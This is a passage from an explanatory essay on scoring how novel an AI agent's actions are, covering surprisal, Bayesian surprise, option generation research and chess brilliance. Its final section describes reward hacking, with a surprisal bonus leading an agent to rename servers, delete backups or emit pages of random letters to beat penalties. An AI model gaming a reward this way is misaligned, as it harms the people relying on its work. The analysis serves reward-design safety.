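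Grouping the wordings solves this. If grouping is impractical, the evaluator can instead add up the probabilities of all actions that are no more likely than the one the agent took. The total is the share of people whose own choice is at least as rare, which is much easier to explain to a manager than a logarithm. It is 50% for any wording of the apology, 100% for any of the 250 servers, and 0.21% for redesigning the nightly job. As surprisals, these shares are 1, 0 and 8.9 bits.

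### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A driver can turn the wheel by any angle, so the probability of one exact angle is zero. To calculate a surprisal, an evaluator has to divide the angles into bins, and the score depends on their width. Suppose people's steering angles in some situation follow a bell curve centred on straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and an agent steers 6 degrees to the left.

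| Bin width (degrees) | Surprisal | Residual information | Surprisal minus entropy | log₂(1 + Pmax − P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.70 | 6.36 | 5.64 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 12.14 | 6.49 | 5.77 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 15.46 | 6.49 | 5.77 | 0.003 |

Making the bins ten times narrower leaves about a tenth of the probability in each, so the surprisal rises by about 3.3 bits every time, without limit. The formula of Macedo and colleagues goes to zero instead, because both of its probabilities vanish. In residual information the shrinking factor cancels, and the score settles at

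log₂ [f(m) / f(a)]

where f is the probability density, here the probability per degree, and m is now the angle at which it is highest. Subtracting the entropy also removes the dependence on bin width, though Dinparastdjadid and colleagues did not include that correction in their comparison.

The evaluator no longer has to choose a bin width, but she still has to choose which variable to measure. Switching from degrees to radians doesn't change the score because it rescales every density by the same factor, but a nonlinear change of variable does because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

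Suppose people's speeds on a road are spread evenly between 20 and 40 km/h. Every speed in that range has the same density, so all of them score zero. An evaluator could just as well describe the same drivers by their braking distances, which grow roughly with the square of speed. Going 1 km/h faster adds twice as much braking distance at 40 km/h as at 20, so the density of braking distances is half as high at 40 km/h as at 20. Changing the measurement therefore raises the score of a driver at 40 km/h from zero to 1 bit.

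The choice of variable works much like a parameter of residual information, even though the Waymo researchers call the measure "parameterless". The evaluator should therefore include it in her specification, along with the grouping rule. She should choose the quantity she cares about, such as the distance to the next car if she is worried about collisions. If she also knows the agent's policy, she can avoid this dependence on the variable by using the KL divergence between the agent's policy and human behaviour, because a change of variable affects both densities equally.

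### Two events in traffic

For Waymo's test of these scores on real behaviour, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues picked only two events, both recorded by the sensors on Waymo's cars. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of the vehicle on its left. In the other, a car with another behind it braked and stopped abruptly during a right turn.

A model trained on real traffic predicted each car's position one second ahead as a mixture of bell curves over possible positions. The researchers compared each prediction with the car's actual position, separately for sideways and forward movement. They expected the scores to peak about 5 seconds into the cut-in recording and 5.5 seconds into the sudden-stop recording. They report that the results showed that surprisal has no floor at zero, especially for the sudden stop.

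The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, and it shows little beyond the fact that a working traffic model can supply the scores. They chose both events because a driver had done something surprising, so the test can't measure how often the scores would also peak in ordinary driving. They also didn't ask any drivers how surprised they were. A stronger test would compute the scores for many hours of unselected traffic and check whether the peaks match sudden braking or drivers' ratings of surprise.

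### Sequences of actions

An agent usually takes many actions in a row, so the evaluator has to combine their scores. The table compares two runs of 100 separate problems like the computing bill. In the first run, the agent always chooses as the engineers do, and in the second it redesigns the nightly job once.

| Choices | Sum (bits) | Mean (bits) | Maximum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary choices | 131 | 1.31 | Usually 3.35 |
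| 99 ordinary choices and one redesign | 140 | 1.40 | 9.97 |

The inventive step barely changes the mean. The sum is little better at revealing it, because the totals of ordinary runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 bits, roughly what the redesign adds.

The maximum is enough to identify the redesign, but a longer run is more likely to contain a rare step by chance. Engineers take one of the three rare options in 0.21% of cases. If their choices are independent, 19% of ordinary runs with 100 steps contain at least one, as do 88% of runs with 1,000 steps. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent's maximum with the maximums of human runs of the same length.

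Length causes trouble in practice too. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, a program reconsidered its model of a person whenever the accumulated surprisal passed a threshold. When the maze or the identity of its exits was hidden from the person, the program tended to reconsider more often in mazes with longer routes. The paper attributes this partly to the total almost always rising. Subtracting the entropy at every step would remove the steady rise, because ordinary steps would average zero, but the total would still drift up and down by chance. Residual information would remove only part of the rise, and ordinary engineers would still accumulate 58 bits over 100 steps.

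Another drawback of residual information is that the scores of the steps in a sequence don't add up to the score of the whole. Suppose that 60% of people start with action A and then split evenly over ten options, while 40% start with B and all continue in the same way. A person who takes A and then one of the ten options scores zero at both steps, since no alternative was more likely at either point. But that sequence has a probability of 6%, compared with 40% for the sequence starting with B, so as a whole it scores log₂(0.40/0.06) = 2.7 bits. The evaluator has to state whether she scored the steps or the whole sequence. In long tasks she may have to score the steps, because finding the most likely sequence can take too much computation.

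### Ordinary steps that make up a new plan

A plan can be new even if each of its steps is common. Suppose that 30% of engineers negotiate a discount and 30% prepare to leave the supplier, but only one in 1,000 does both, using the preparations as leverage in the negotiation. If the baseline scores the steps separately, each scores 1.737 bits and the plan scores 3.47. If the baseline conditions on the first step, the second has a probability of 0.001/0.3, or 1 in 300, and scores 8.23 bits, which brings the total to 9.97.

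Taking the history into account is not enough for long plans, because a plan's novelty may be spread thinly over dozens of steps that each follow naturally from the one before. The total will be high, but so will the total for almost any long sequence, because two people rarely carry out even a routine task in exactly the same steps. As with an apology and its wording, part of the total comes from the plan and the rest from how the agent carries it out. A sequence with 131 bits could be a 2-bit plan with 129 bits of incidental detail, or a 12-bit plan with 119. The total is therefore only an upper limit on the plan's surprisal.

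To measure how unusual the plan is, the evaluator has to treat it as a single action. She can then group human sequences by plan and count them. If she has too few human sequences, she can generate 10,000 from the human baseline, after checking that its long sequences resemble those of people. If none of the 10,000 follows the agent's plan, the rule of three supports a score of at least 11.7 bits under that baseline.

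### How much an observer learns

The scores so far measure how unlikely an action is. Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs. If b(h) is the probability that the observer gives to a hypothesis h beforehand, and b′(h) the probability afterwards, then

Bayesian surprise = Σ b(h) log₂ [b(h) / b′(h)]

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the earlier beliefs from the later ones. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 95% chance that an agent is careful and a 5% chance that it is reckless. She expects a careful agent to delete the backups in 0.01% of cases and a reckless one in 1.81%. Her overall probability for the deletion is then 0.1%, so its surprisal under her beliefs is 9.97 bits. Learning of the deletion should raise her probability that the agent is reckless to 90.5%, which gives a Bayesian surprise of 2.95 bits.

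Now suppose that she expects careful and reckless agents alike to redesign the nightly job with a probability of 0.001. The redesign also has a surprisal of 9.97 bits, but it leaves her beliefs unchanged, so its Bayesian surprise is zero. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* proves a formula that explains the difference. If the thing she observes does not itself change over time,

Bayesian surprise = average surprisal under the separate hypotheses − surprisal under the overall prediction

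where the average uses her earlier beliefs as weights. For the deletion, this is 12.913 − 9.966 = 2.947 bits. An action tells the observer something only if her hypotheses disagree about how likely it is.

Bayesian surprise thus separates two actions that surprisal treats alike, but it measures only how much beliefs change, not in which direction. If the manager had also considered that the agent might be unusually inventive, the redesign could have changed her beliefs as much as the deletion did. If she had already been sure that the agent was reckless, the deletion would have taught her almost nothing. When an observer knows that an agent picks among the 250 servers at random, each pick has a surprisal of about 8 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it doesn't change the observer's beliefs. This difference matters for agents drawn to random noise.

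Figures from different papers may not be comparable. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues calculate the divergence of the later beliefs from the earlier ones, which would give 3.47 bits for the deletion instead of 2.95.

They also found that Bayesian surprise is seldom zero in traffic. Their model predicted where a car would be at a given moment. Two seconds later, it made a new prediction for the same moment. The newer prediction is usually more precise, so the two predictions differ even if nothing odd has happened. Similarly, a driver with the turn signal on may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Observers learn a lot when they find out which, but neither outcome surprises them.

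The researchers therefore designed another measure, called Antithesis. It applies the divergence formula only to outcomes that have become more likely and whose surprisal was previously above the entropy, which serves as the threshold for what counts as unexpected. On the two traffic events, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise was.

### Where the scores fit among measures of surprise

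*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* sorts 18 definitions into four groups by whether they measure failed predictions, signs that the environment has changed, surprise corrected for the observer's confidence, or information gained. Surprisal is in the first group and Bayesian surprise is in the last.

Residual information, which appeared a year later, belongs to the same group as surprisal, but the two are not interchangeable. Under the taxonomy, two measures are indistinguishable if one is always a strictly increasing function of the other, as with surprisal and 1 − P. Surprisal and residual information don't meet this condition because they can rank actions differently. Picking one of the 250 servers has a higher surprisal than negotiating a discount (7.97 bits against 1.74) but lower residual information (0 against 1).

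The measures of change could help someone who monitors an agent over a long period. One of them, the Bayes factor surprise, divides the probability of an observation if the environment has just changed by its probability if nothing has changed. Suppose an action has a probability of 5% for an agent the monitor knows nothing about, but 0.05% for an agent with this one's record. The ratio is 100, which is a reason to check whether someone has replaced or retrained the agent. A high ratio is not evidence that the action is novel in the sense of being improbable under the human baseline, because people might take the same action every day.

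### Which score suits which question

| Question | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How rarely do people take this action here? | Surprisal | High for every choice among many equal options |
| How much rarer is it than the most common choice? | Residual information | Zero for every action if the baseline is ignorant |
| Is it more unusual than people's choices usually are? | Surprisal minus entropy | Needs the whole distribution |
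| How many people make a choice at least this rare? | Total probability of all actions no more likely than this one | Depends on how the evaluator groups actions |
| How unusual is a continuous action, such as a steering angle? | Residual information, using densities | Changes under a nonlinear change of variable |
| Does the agent's behaviour as a whole differ from people's? | KL divergence from the human baseline | Needs the agent's own probabilities |
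| Did a long run contain one very unusual step? | Maximum surprisal | Compare with human runs of the same length |
| Is the plan new, even if its steps are not? | Surprisal of the plan as a single action | Needs a rule for what counts as the same plan |
| Did the action change what an observer believes? | Bayesian surprise | Depends on the observer and ignores the direction of the change |

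## Telling useful novelty from mistakes, nonsense and harm

Redesigning the nightly job and deleting the backups get the same novelty score, because one engineer in 1,000 does each. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to find out why so few people take each action, or judge each action's value directly.

### Not thought of, or thought of and rejected

People can only choose an action on purpose if it has come to mind. Write c for the chance that an action comes to a person's mind, and s for the chance that someone who has thought of it then chooses it. The probability of the action is

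p = c × s

and its surprisal splits into two parts:

surprisal = −log₂ c − log₂ s

Suppose two engineers in 1,000 think of redesigning the nightly job, and half of them do it. Half of all engineers think of deleting the backups, perhaps to save on storage costs, but only two in 1,000 of those do it. The table adds invented figures for renaming every server.

| Action | c | s | Bits from c | Bits from s |
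|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the nightly job | 0.002 | 0.5 | 8.97 | 1.00 |
| Delete the backups | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 8.97 |
| Rename every server | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

The redesign and deleting the backups both score 10 bits. About 9 of those bits come from people not thinking of the action in the case of the redesign, and from people thinking of it and deciding against it in the case of the backups.

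After the match against Lee Sedol, Google wrote that AlphaGo can find solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". The remark covers both causes, although the first can turn into the second. A Go student who learns that a move is bad will reject it at first (a low s), and after years of practice may no longer consider it (a low c). Move 37 resembled a familiar shape but was one line further from the edge than usual, so a professional might have rejected it at once or never considered it.

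Consumer researchers have long divided choice in the same way. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) recounts that shoppers first form a small "consideration set" and then choose from it, because recalling and comparing every brand would take too much effort. *Retrieval-constrained valuation* tested a model with both steps on open-ended choices in several categories of goods. The model predicted people's choices better than models with only the recall step or only the valuation step.

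The formula leaves out mistakes, since someone who mistypes a command never considered or chose the result. Adding e for the chance of a slip gives p = c × s + e, and for harmful actions e may be larger than c × s. If eight of the ten engineers who deleted the backups did so by accident, the probability of a deliberate deletion is 0.0002, and its surprisal is 12.3 bits, compared with 9.97 when the accidents are counted. An evaluator who wants to know how unusual an agent's decision was should exclude human slips from the count, if the records show which actions were slips.

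### What comes to mind

An action's value affects whether people think of it, so a low c is not a reliable sign of harmless novelty. It would be if people failed to think of actions only because they lacked the idea.

In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018) invented a hobby called "flubbing" and showed 400 participants how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week. Each amount came with a health grade from A+ to D−. Some participants read that doctors recommend flubbing as much as possible, and others read that more than a few minutes a week is dangerous. Everyone then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was dangerous, although the health information did not affect which amounts people saw. Participants' estimates of the average amount differed much less, at 49 and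 41 minutes.

Bear and colleagues then compared three formulas for the chance that an amount comes to mind. One used only the amount's frequency, one added its frequency and goodness, and one multiplied them. The product fitted best, even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters. Ignoring a small constant for random answers, the fitted formula implies that an amount with the worst grade comes to mind about a nineteenth as often as an equally common amount with the best grade, so goodness alone makes a difference of 4.2 bits in c.

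In a follow-up with 101 participants, some saw labels for health and others saw labels for the altitude at which people flubbed, which made no difference to how good it was. The health labels had the larger effect, so extra information alone doesn't explain the result, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.038). The researchers also asked about 40 everyday quantities, such as hours of television in a day. For 26 of them, the average first answer lay between what other people called average and what they called ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

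Phillips and Cushman (2017) studied immoral actions more directly than a question about numbers of minutes can, in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether it was possible for the person to take a taxi, hijack a passing car, sell the car in exchange for a ride, or levitate. There were 144 such possibilities. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds for each answer, and the others had as long as they liked.

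In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips reports that people with time to think rarely said immoral or irrational actions were impossible. Under time pressure, they said so almost 40% of the time, while their answers about ordinary actions hardly changed. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect for immoral actions in a registered report, for which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data.

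This evidence about c is indirect because the participants read each action on a screen instead of having to think of it themselves. If the 40% would never have thought of the immoral action, but would otherwise have been as likely to think of it as everyone else, c would fall to 60% of its normal value, which would add 0.7 bits to the surprisal.

A later study with 240 actions, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, illustrates the difficulty for a novelty score. In one story, a mother discovers that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one child is allergic. One immoral action is telling everyone that the cake has no nuts, and one improbable action is discovering a nut-free cake in the house. Other participants rated how improbable all the actions were. They rated the immoral actions only slightly less improbable than those designed to be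 improbable, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### What people consider and what they choose

The best evidence for treating c and s as separate quantities comes from *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, by Morris, Phillips and colleagues. In the first study, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the situation.

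The dishes that came to mind were mostly ones that people liked in general. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (0.47 against 0.16 in standardised units), but the final choice depended almost entirely on suitability. Of the dishes that came to mind, 49% were above the midpoint of the suitability scale, compared with 85% of the dishes people chose.

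Morris and colleagues could estimate c for foods only up to an unknown factor, because nobody knows how many dishes a person could have thought of but didn't. They avoided this problem in later experiments by using the 12 months of the year as the options. Participants first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They then named a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, a task to which the points were irrelevant. Months with more points still came to mind more often, but once a month came to mind, its points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

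The effect of the points on c was small. In the first of these experiments, the odds that a month came to mind were about 42% higher for the best month than for the worst, a difference of half a bit. The very worst months came to mind somewhat more often than a straight-line trend would predict. In a version where the months took points away instead of earning them, the researchers found no significant effect. Strikingly bad actions may therefore come to mind more easily than moderately bad ones. Many engineers may think of deleting the backups, for example, because it is a famous kind of disaster.

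Even a sensible person will miss good options. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and limited time. The agent shortlisted actions by how well they had worked in the past, then closely examined only those. The best shortlist had between 2 and 12 actions, unless past success perfectly predicted present value. Such an agent would often miss an action that is usually poor but excellent in the present situation, which is an action with a low c and a high s.

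These studies suggest that an action's badness can change c by between half a bit and about four bits. The redesign and the deletion in the computing-bill example differ by 8 bits in c, so the split would still separate them, but a smaller difference might not be enough to tell two actions apart. Suppose that deleting the backups would come to mind for half of all engineers if it were harmless, and that its harmfulness cuts this share to a nineteenth of its size, as with the worst grade in the flubbing study. Then c is 0.027 and, since the recorded probability is still 0.001, s must be 0.037. The deletion gets 5.2 bits from c and 4.7 from s. More than half of its score therefore looks like innocent novelty, so a low c doesn't show that an action is harmless.

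Other influences on c have little to do with the action itself. *Risk preferences in option generation* asked people to list options for loosely defined situations and rate the risk of each, and found that people who take more risks also think of riskier options. A conference paper that Cushman co-wrote found signs that people decide whether to keep looking based on how good their options are so far. If so, engineers who see that they can switch off many idle servers may stop there, and c for the redesign will be lower than in a company with no idle servers. According to a study of more than 2,000 people by Tracey Mills and Jonathan Phillips, described in Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind* (2023), even typicality and value together may not fully explain what comes to mind.

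### Estimating the split

An evaluator can estimate c and s by having people list options first and judge them afterwards:

1. Put a first group of people in the agent's situation and let each person choose. Straight afterwards, ask for every option that came to mind, including those they dismissed at once. The share who list the agent's action is an estimate of c.
2. Sort the answers with the grouping rule from the specification, and add the agent's action to the list if nobody named it.
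3. Show the combined list to a second group with the same skills, and ask each person to choose. The share who pick the agent's action is an estimate of s.
4. Ask the second group whether each option would work, whether it would harm anyone, and why they rejected the ones they did.
5. Multiply the two shares and compare the result with how often people take the action in existing records.

In the first step, people choose before they list options, as in the food study, because listing them first might change the choice. The last step tests the method, because if the product is far from the recorded frequency, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

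With 1,000 people in each group and the figures from the first table, about two would list the redesign and 500 would choose it once they saw it. About 500 would list deleting the backups and two would choose it. Because so few people list the redesign, the 95% confidence interval for its c part is wide, from 7.1 to 12 bits, but all of it is far above the deletion's 1 bit.

The split can also reduce the number of people needed. An evaluator needs about 10,000 people to expect ten instances of an action with a probability of 0.001. If c and s are both about 0.032, she needs only about 320 people in each group to expect ten to list the action and ten to choose it. The reduction is smaller when nearly all the surprisal comes from one factor, as it does for the redesign and the deletion, where she needs 5,000 people to expect ten cases of the rarer event.

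The main weakness is the third step, because the people who think of an action may differ from the people who read about it. The few engineers who think of redesigning the nightly job probably understand it well. If half of them would go ahead but only a tenth of those who read about it would, the estimated probability is 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and the score is 2.3 bits too high. The error can also go the other way, because people may choose an option when its presence on the list makes it seem acceptable. People may also leave actions they would rather not admit to off the first list, which makes c look too low for the harmful actions that an evaluator wants to identify.

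Of the two numbers, s is the better guide to usefulness. An action that many competent people would take once they knew about it is unlikely to be nonsense or obviously harmful. A low s is more ambiguous, since experts sometimes reject good ideas out of habit. The reasons from the fourth step can help distinguish a warning, such as "it would destroy our data", from a habit, such as "we never do it that way", which is a reason to test the idea.

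### Rarity in creativity tests

Psychologists have met the problem of rare nonsense in tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. A common test gives people a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Scorers often reward rarity, for instance by giving a point for any use that fewer than 5% of test-takers name. Under this rule, a nonsensical answer such as "marry it" earns the same point as a workable one such as "grind it up to make red paint".

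Neither raising the threshold nor replacing it with surprisal helps, because the second answer may well be rarer. Test-takers write down most of what comes to mind, so these tests largely measure c. "Marry it" has a low count, so a low c can indicate nonsense as well as a good idea that others missed.

Rarity also depends on who else took the test. In a class of 30, an answer that one person gives has a share of 3.3% and earns the point. But in about one in seven such classes, an answer that 10% of people would give appears exactly once and earns the point there too. People who write longer lists also have more chances to include something rare, so the total partly measures how much they write.

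For these reasons, researchers often have judges rate the answers or remove those that aren't real uses. This fits the usual definition of creativity in psychology, which requires a product to be effective as well as original, as Yang and Tuzhilin note. Rating answers takes more work than counting them, and judges disagree, but they use information that the counts don't contain.

### Brilliant moves in chess

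Chess players mark a move they consider brilliant with two exclamation points, and researchers can use these marks to check what people value in a surprising move. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 games that users of the chess site Lichess had annotated. The games contained 820 moves marked as brilliant, 1,637 marked as good, and 4,518 with other comments that did not call them bad.

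They analysed each move with Leela, an engine far stronger than any person, and a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1,900. Each engine searched the position five times, examining between 10 and 100,000 positions. The researchers used these searches to calculate 3,980 features per move, including the estimated chance of winning and the number of promising alternatives. They then trained a neural network to predict which moves people had marked as brilliant.

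The network was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler model reached 61% using only the two engines' estimated chances of winning from the longest search, and 68% using their estimates from all five search lengths. How the evaluation changes during the search therefore helps identify brilliant moves, beyond what the final evaluation shows. After a search of 10 positions, brilliant moves tended to look worse than the others, and after longer searches they looked better.

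Zaidi and Guerzhoy also tested the role of the weaker engine, Maia. They set Maia's estimated chance of winning after each move to the lowest possible value, left Leela's estimate unchanged, and ran the network again. The predicted brilliance rose by 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This increase fits the idea that people admire good moves that are hard to see. But the effect is small, and it concerns the network's predictions, since the researchers didn't ask people to judge a move again after making it harder to find. The comparison of short and long searches is better evidence for this idea.

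The 79% is also a poor guide to how useful the network would be in practice. The network recognised 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. Suppose one move in 100 is brilliant. Out of 10,000 moves, the network would correctly flag 71 and wrongly flag 1,485, so only about 5% of the flagged moves would be brilliant. Because the data excluded moves that annotators had called bad, the study also doesn't show how well the network separates brilliant moves from rare blunders, the distinction that matters most for a novelty score.

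An evaluator can still borrow the design by replacing Maia with the action's probability under the human baseline, and Leela with a careful assessment of what the action achieves. An action that is improbable under the baseline and judged good in the assessment is a candidate for useful novelty.

### Multiplying rarity by value

Yang and Tuzhilin turn this idea into a formula by multiplying newness, value and surprise. They raise each part to a power fitted to the data, so some parts can count more than others.

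The researchers tested the formula on chess moves that experts had commented on. Three language models classified each move as creative or not based on its comment, and the researchers kept only the moves on which all three agreed. Of the 639 moves left, 78% were creative, because experts mostly comment on interesting moves. Given one creative move and one other move picked at random, the basic formula scores the creative one higher about 62% of the time. A more flexible version does so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

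This is weak support for the formula. The basic version's result varied by about 8 percentage points between parts of the data. The researchers didn't report how well surprise or value would do alone, so the test doesn't show that multiplying them helps. They also took their measure of value directly from Stockfish, whose evaluation is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. Unless they adjusted it for the player to move, it shows who is winning rather than how much the move helped.

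Their correlations are more informative than the test of the formula. Surprise and value were almost uncorrelated, at −0.03 for chess moves and 0.03 for paintings. For paintings, surprise was measured as surprisal, with the probability estimated from earlier paintings, and value was the highest auction price. Other measures of value might give different results, but we can't assume that rarity indicates value.

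Yang and Tuzhilin reject formulas that add the parts, because an object could then score well without having all of them, as the computing-bill example shows. The table measures rarity by surprisal, leaves out newness, and counts negative values as zero in the multiplication.

| Action | Value | Value + surprisal | Value × surprisal | Money saved × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off idle servers | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
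| Negotiate a discount | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Move to a cheaper region | 0.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Redesign the nightly job | 1.5 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Delete the backups | −5 | 5.0 | 0 | 15.9 |
| Rename every server | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the scores puts renaming every server first and deleting the backups above all three ordinary options. Multiplying them makes the redesign the clear winner and gives both bad options zero. That result depends on how value is measured. The last column uses the same multiplication but counts only the money saved, without subtracting anything for the lost data. Deleting the backups saves slightly more than the redesign (1.6 against 1.5) and wins with a score of 15.9.

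An evaluator could easily make this mistake by looking at results too soon. Suppose the deletion saves 1.6, and there is a 5% chance that the company later needs the backups and loses 132. The expected value is 1.6 − 0.05 × 132 = −5. But in 19 cases out of 20 nothing goes wrong, and an evaluator who looks only at what happened will record 1.6. Multiplying by surprisal makes the error worse for rare actions, whose long-term effects people have had few chances to discover.

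The ranking also depends on the baseline for value. The table uses doing nothing as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the usual choice of switching off idle servers, the redesign has a value of 0.5 and scores 5.0, and every other option scores zero. Counting negative values as zero also has a drawback, because deleting the backups then gets the same score as the harmless but pointless renaming.

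Even with a perfect measure of value, multiplying it by surprisal lets rarity make up for poor quality. An action with a value of 0.15 that one person in a million would take scores 0.15 × 19.9 = 3.0, more than moving the work to a cheaper region. An evaluator looking for inventive solutions would rarely want that. Setting a minimum value and a maximum acceptable harm first, then ranking the remaining actions by surprisal, is safer. In the example, requiring a value of at least 1 leaves the redesign and switching off idle servers, and the redesign ranks first. These limits matter even more if a developer adds surprisal to a reward, because training will then search for whatever scores highest.

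### How good was move 37?

Later analysis gives more support for calling Move 37 surprising than for calling it brilliant, though it is the standard example of a move that was both. According to much stronger Go programs, it was a good move that barely changed the chances of winning. Several other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was sound. A recent version of KataGo's network, which learned from games against itself, gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2 bits, compared with 13.3 under the model of human play.

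The move's score under the product rule therefore depends on what counts as zero value. It would score high if value were measured by the quality of the resulting position, but almost zero if value were measured by the gain over the next-best move. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game has the same surprisal, but Google credits that move with winning him the game.

Move 37 was still important, because it showed professionals that a kind of move they had learned to avoid could work. That knowledge may have been worth more than the move's effect on one game, but it is a different sort of value, and an evaluator who wants to count it has to say so and find a way to measure it.

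### Short descriptions as a filter for noise

Simplicity theory, which the French cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles developed, offers a way to remove some nonsense without judging value. It explains why people find certain events remarkable. In a lottery with six numbers, the draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is as likely as any other, yet it would make the news. According to the theory, an event is unexpected to the degree that it is easier to describe than to produce:

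unexpectedness = generation complexity − description complexity

Generation complexity and description complexity are both measured in bits. The generation complexity is the length of the shortest account of how the world could produce the event, and for a lottery draw it equals the surprisal. The description complexity is the length of the shortest description that picks out the event. An ordinary draw has to be described by giving all six numbers, so the difference between the two complexities is near zero. The draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a much shorter description, "the first six numbers", so the difference is large.

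A novelty score can use the human baseline's surprisal in place of the generation complexity. Picking one of 250 identical servers then scores zero, because the choice has a surprisal of about 8 bits and saying which server was picked also takes about 8 bits. The correction also works for much larger amounts of noise, such as a file name of 20 random letters. If every letter is equally likely, the string has a surprisal of 94 bits, and describing it also takes 94 bits. This leaves only the surprisal of using a random name at all, minus the few bits needed to say so. Residual information would also give the string zero, but only because all strings are equally likely, whereas simplicity theory can discount a meaningless string even when people strongly prefer some other name.

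The filter doesn't catch nonsense that is easy to describe. Suppose an observer can identify any of the six ways to cut the bill with a 5-bit phrase. Subtracting those 5 bits leaves 5.0 bits for the redesign, 5.0 for deleting the backups and 8.3 for renaming every server, so the pointless renaming still scores highest and the harmful deletion still ties with the inventive redesign.

The filter can also reject good ideas that take a long time to explain. If the redesign depends on an unusual combination of 12 settings, describing it may take as many bits as its surprisal. An expert with a name for that combination could describe it in a few bits, so the result depends on the observer's vocabulary. There is also no general method for finding the shortest possible description, so an evaluator has to estimate its length, for example with a compression program or a language model. Description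 length is still useful for discarding random strings and random sequences of commands before people spend time on them, but someone has to judge whether the remaining actions work and what damage they could do.

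## What happens when surprisal is used as a reward

A developer who wants an agent to find ideas like the redesigned nightly job could add the score to the agent's training reward:

reward(a) = value(a) + λ × surprisal(a)

The second term is a novelty bonus, and λ is the amount of value that one bit of surprisal is worth. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the action with the highest total, whether that total comes from value or from rarity.

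### Why a single action wins

If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), its average reward is

Σ p(a) × [value(a) + λ × surprisal(a)]

The agent's expected reward is a weighted average of the actions' rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The agent reaches that maximum by taking the highest-scoring action every time, so the best policy has no variety unless two actions tie for the highest score. Repetition doesn't reduce the bonus because the human baseline stays fixed, so the hundredth redesign in a row earns the same 9.97 bits as the first.

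The table shows the reward for each way of cutting the computing bill at four settings of λ.

| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off idle servers | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| Negotiate a discount | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.77 | 2.12 |
| Move to a cheaper region | 0.80 | 1.14 | 2.48 | 3.15 |
| Redesign the nightly job | 1.50 | 2.50 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| Delete the backups | −5.00 | −4.00 | −0.02 | 1.98 |
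| Rename every server | 0 | 1.33 | 6.64 | 9.30 |

Renaming every server has 3.32 bits more surprisal than the redesign and 1.5 less value, so it scores higher once λ exceeds 1.5/3.32 = 0.45. Deleting the backups never scores highest on this list, because the redesign has the same surprisal and more value. But it scores higher than switching off idle servers once λ exceeds 6/9.23 = 0.65, so an agent with only those two options would delete the backups above that threshold.

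Even much smaller bonuses do damage. Above about 0.08, renaming the servers earns more reward than any of the three common options, so an agent that never discovers the redesign would end up renaming servers.

The redesign already scores highest at λ = 0. If the values are accurate, a bonus cannot improve the final choice, because maximising value alone selects the most valuable action. A bonus can help only during training, by leading the agent to try good actions it otherwise would not.

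Surprisal has no upper limit, so a rare enough action can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a harmful action carries a penalty of 1,000. Then 10,000 bits of surprisal would cancel the penalty. Random letters have 4.7 bits of surprisal each, so an agent that earns the bonus for its exact output could reach that total with about 2,100 of them, roughly a page of text.

Training also pushes the agent toward rare actions whose surprisal the human baseline overestimates. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true surprisal of 8 bits, and the baseline model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 bits. The highest estimate will be about 17.7 bits on average. Scoring one action picked in advance gives a typical error of 3 bits, but training on the score steers the agent toward the largest overestimate it can find.

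### Caps, value thresholds and permission checks

A cap on the surprisal that counts limits the bonus. If surprisal above 8 bits earns nothing more and λ is 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.8. The redesign then scores 2.3, renaming the servers 0.8 and deleting the backups −4.2. An action can outscore a more valuable one only if the difference in value is less than 0.8, so the developer can choose the cap and λ to keep that loss to an amount she would accept. The cap should also be no higher than the surprisal scores for which she has checked the human baseline.

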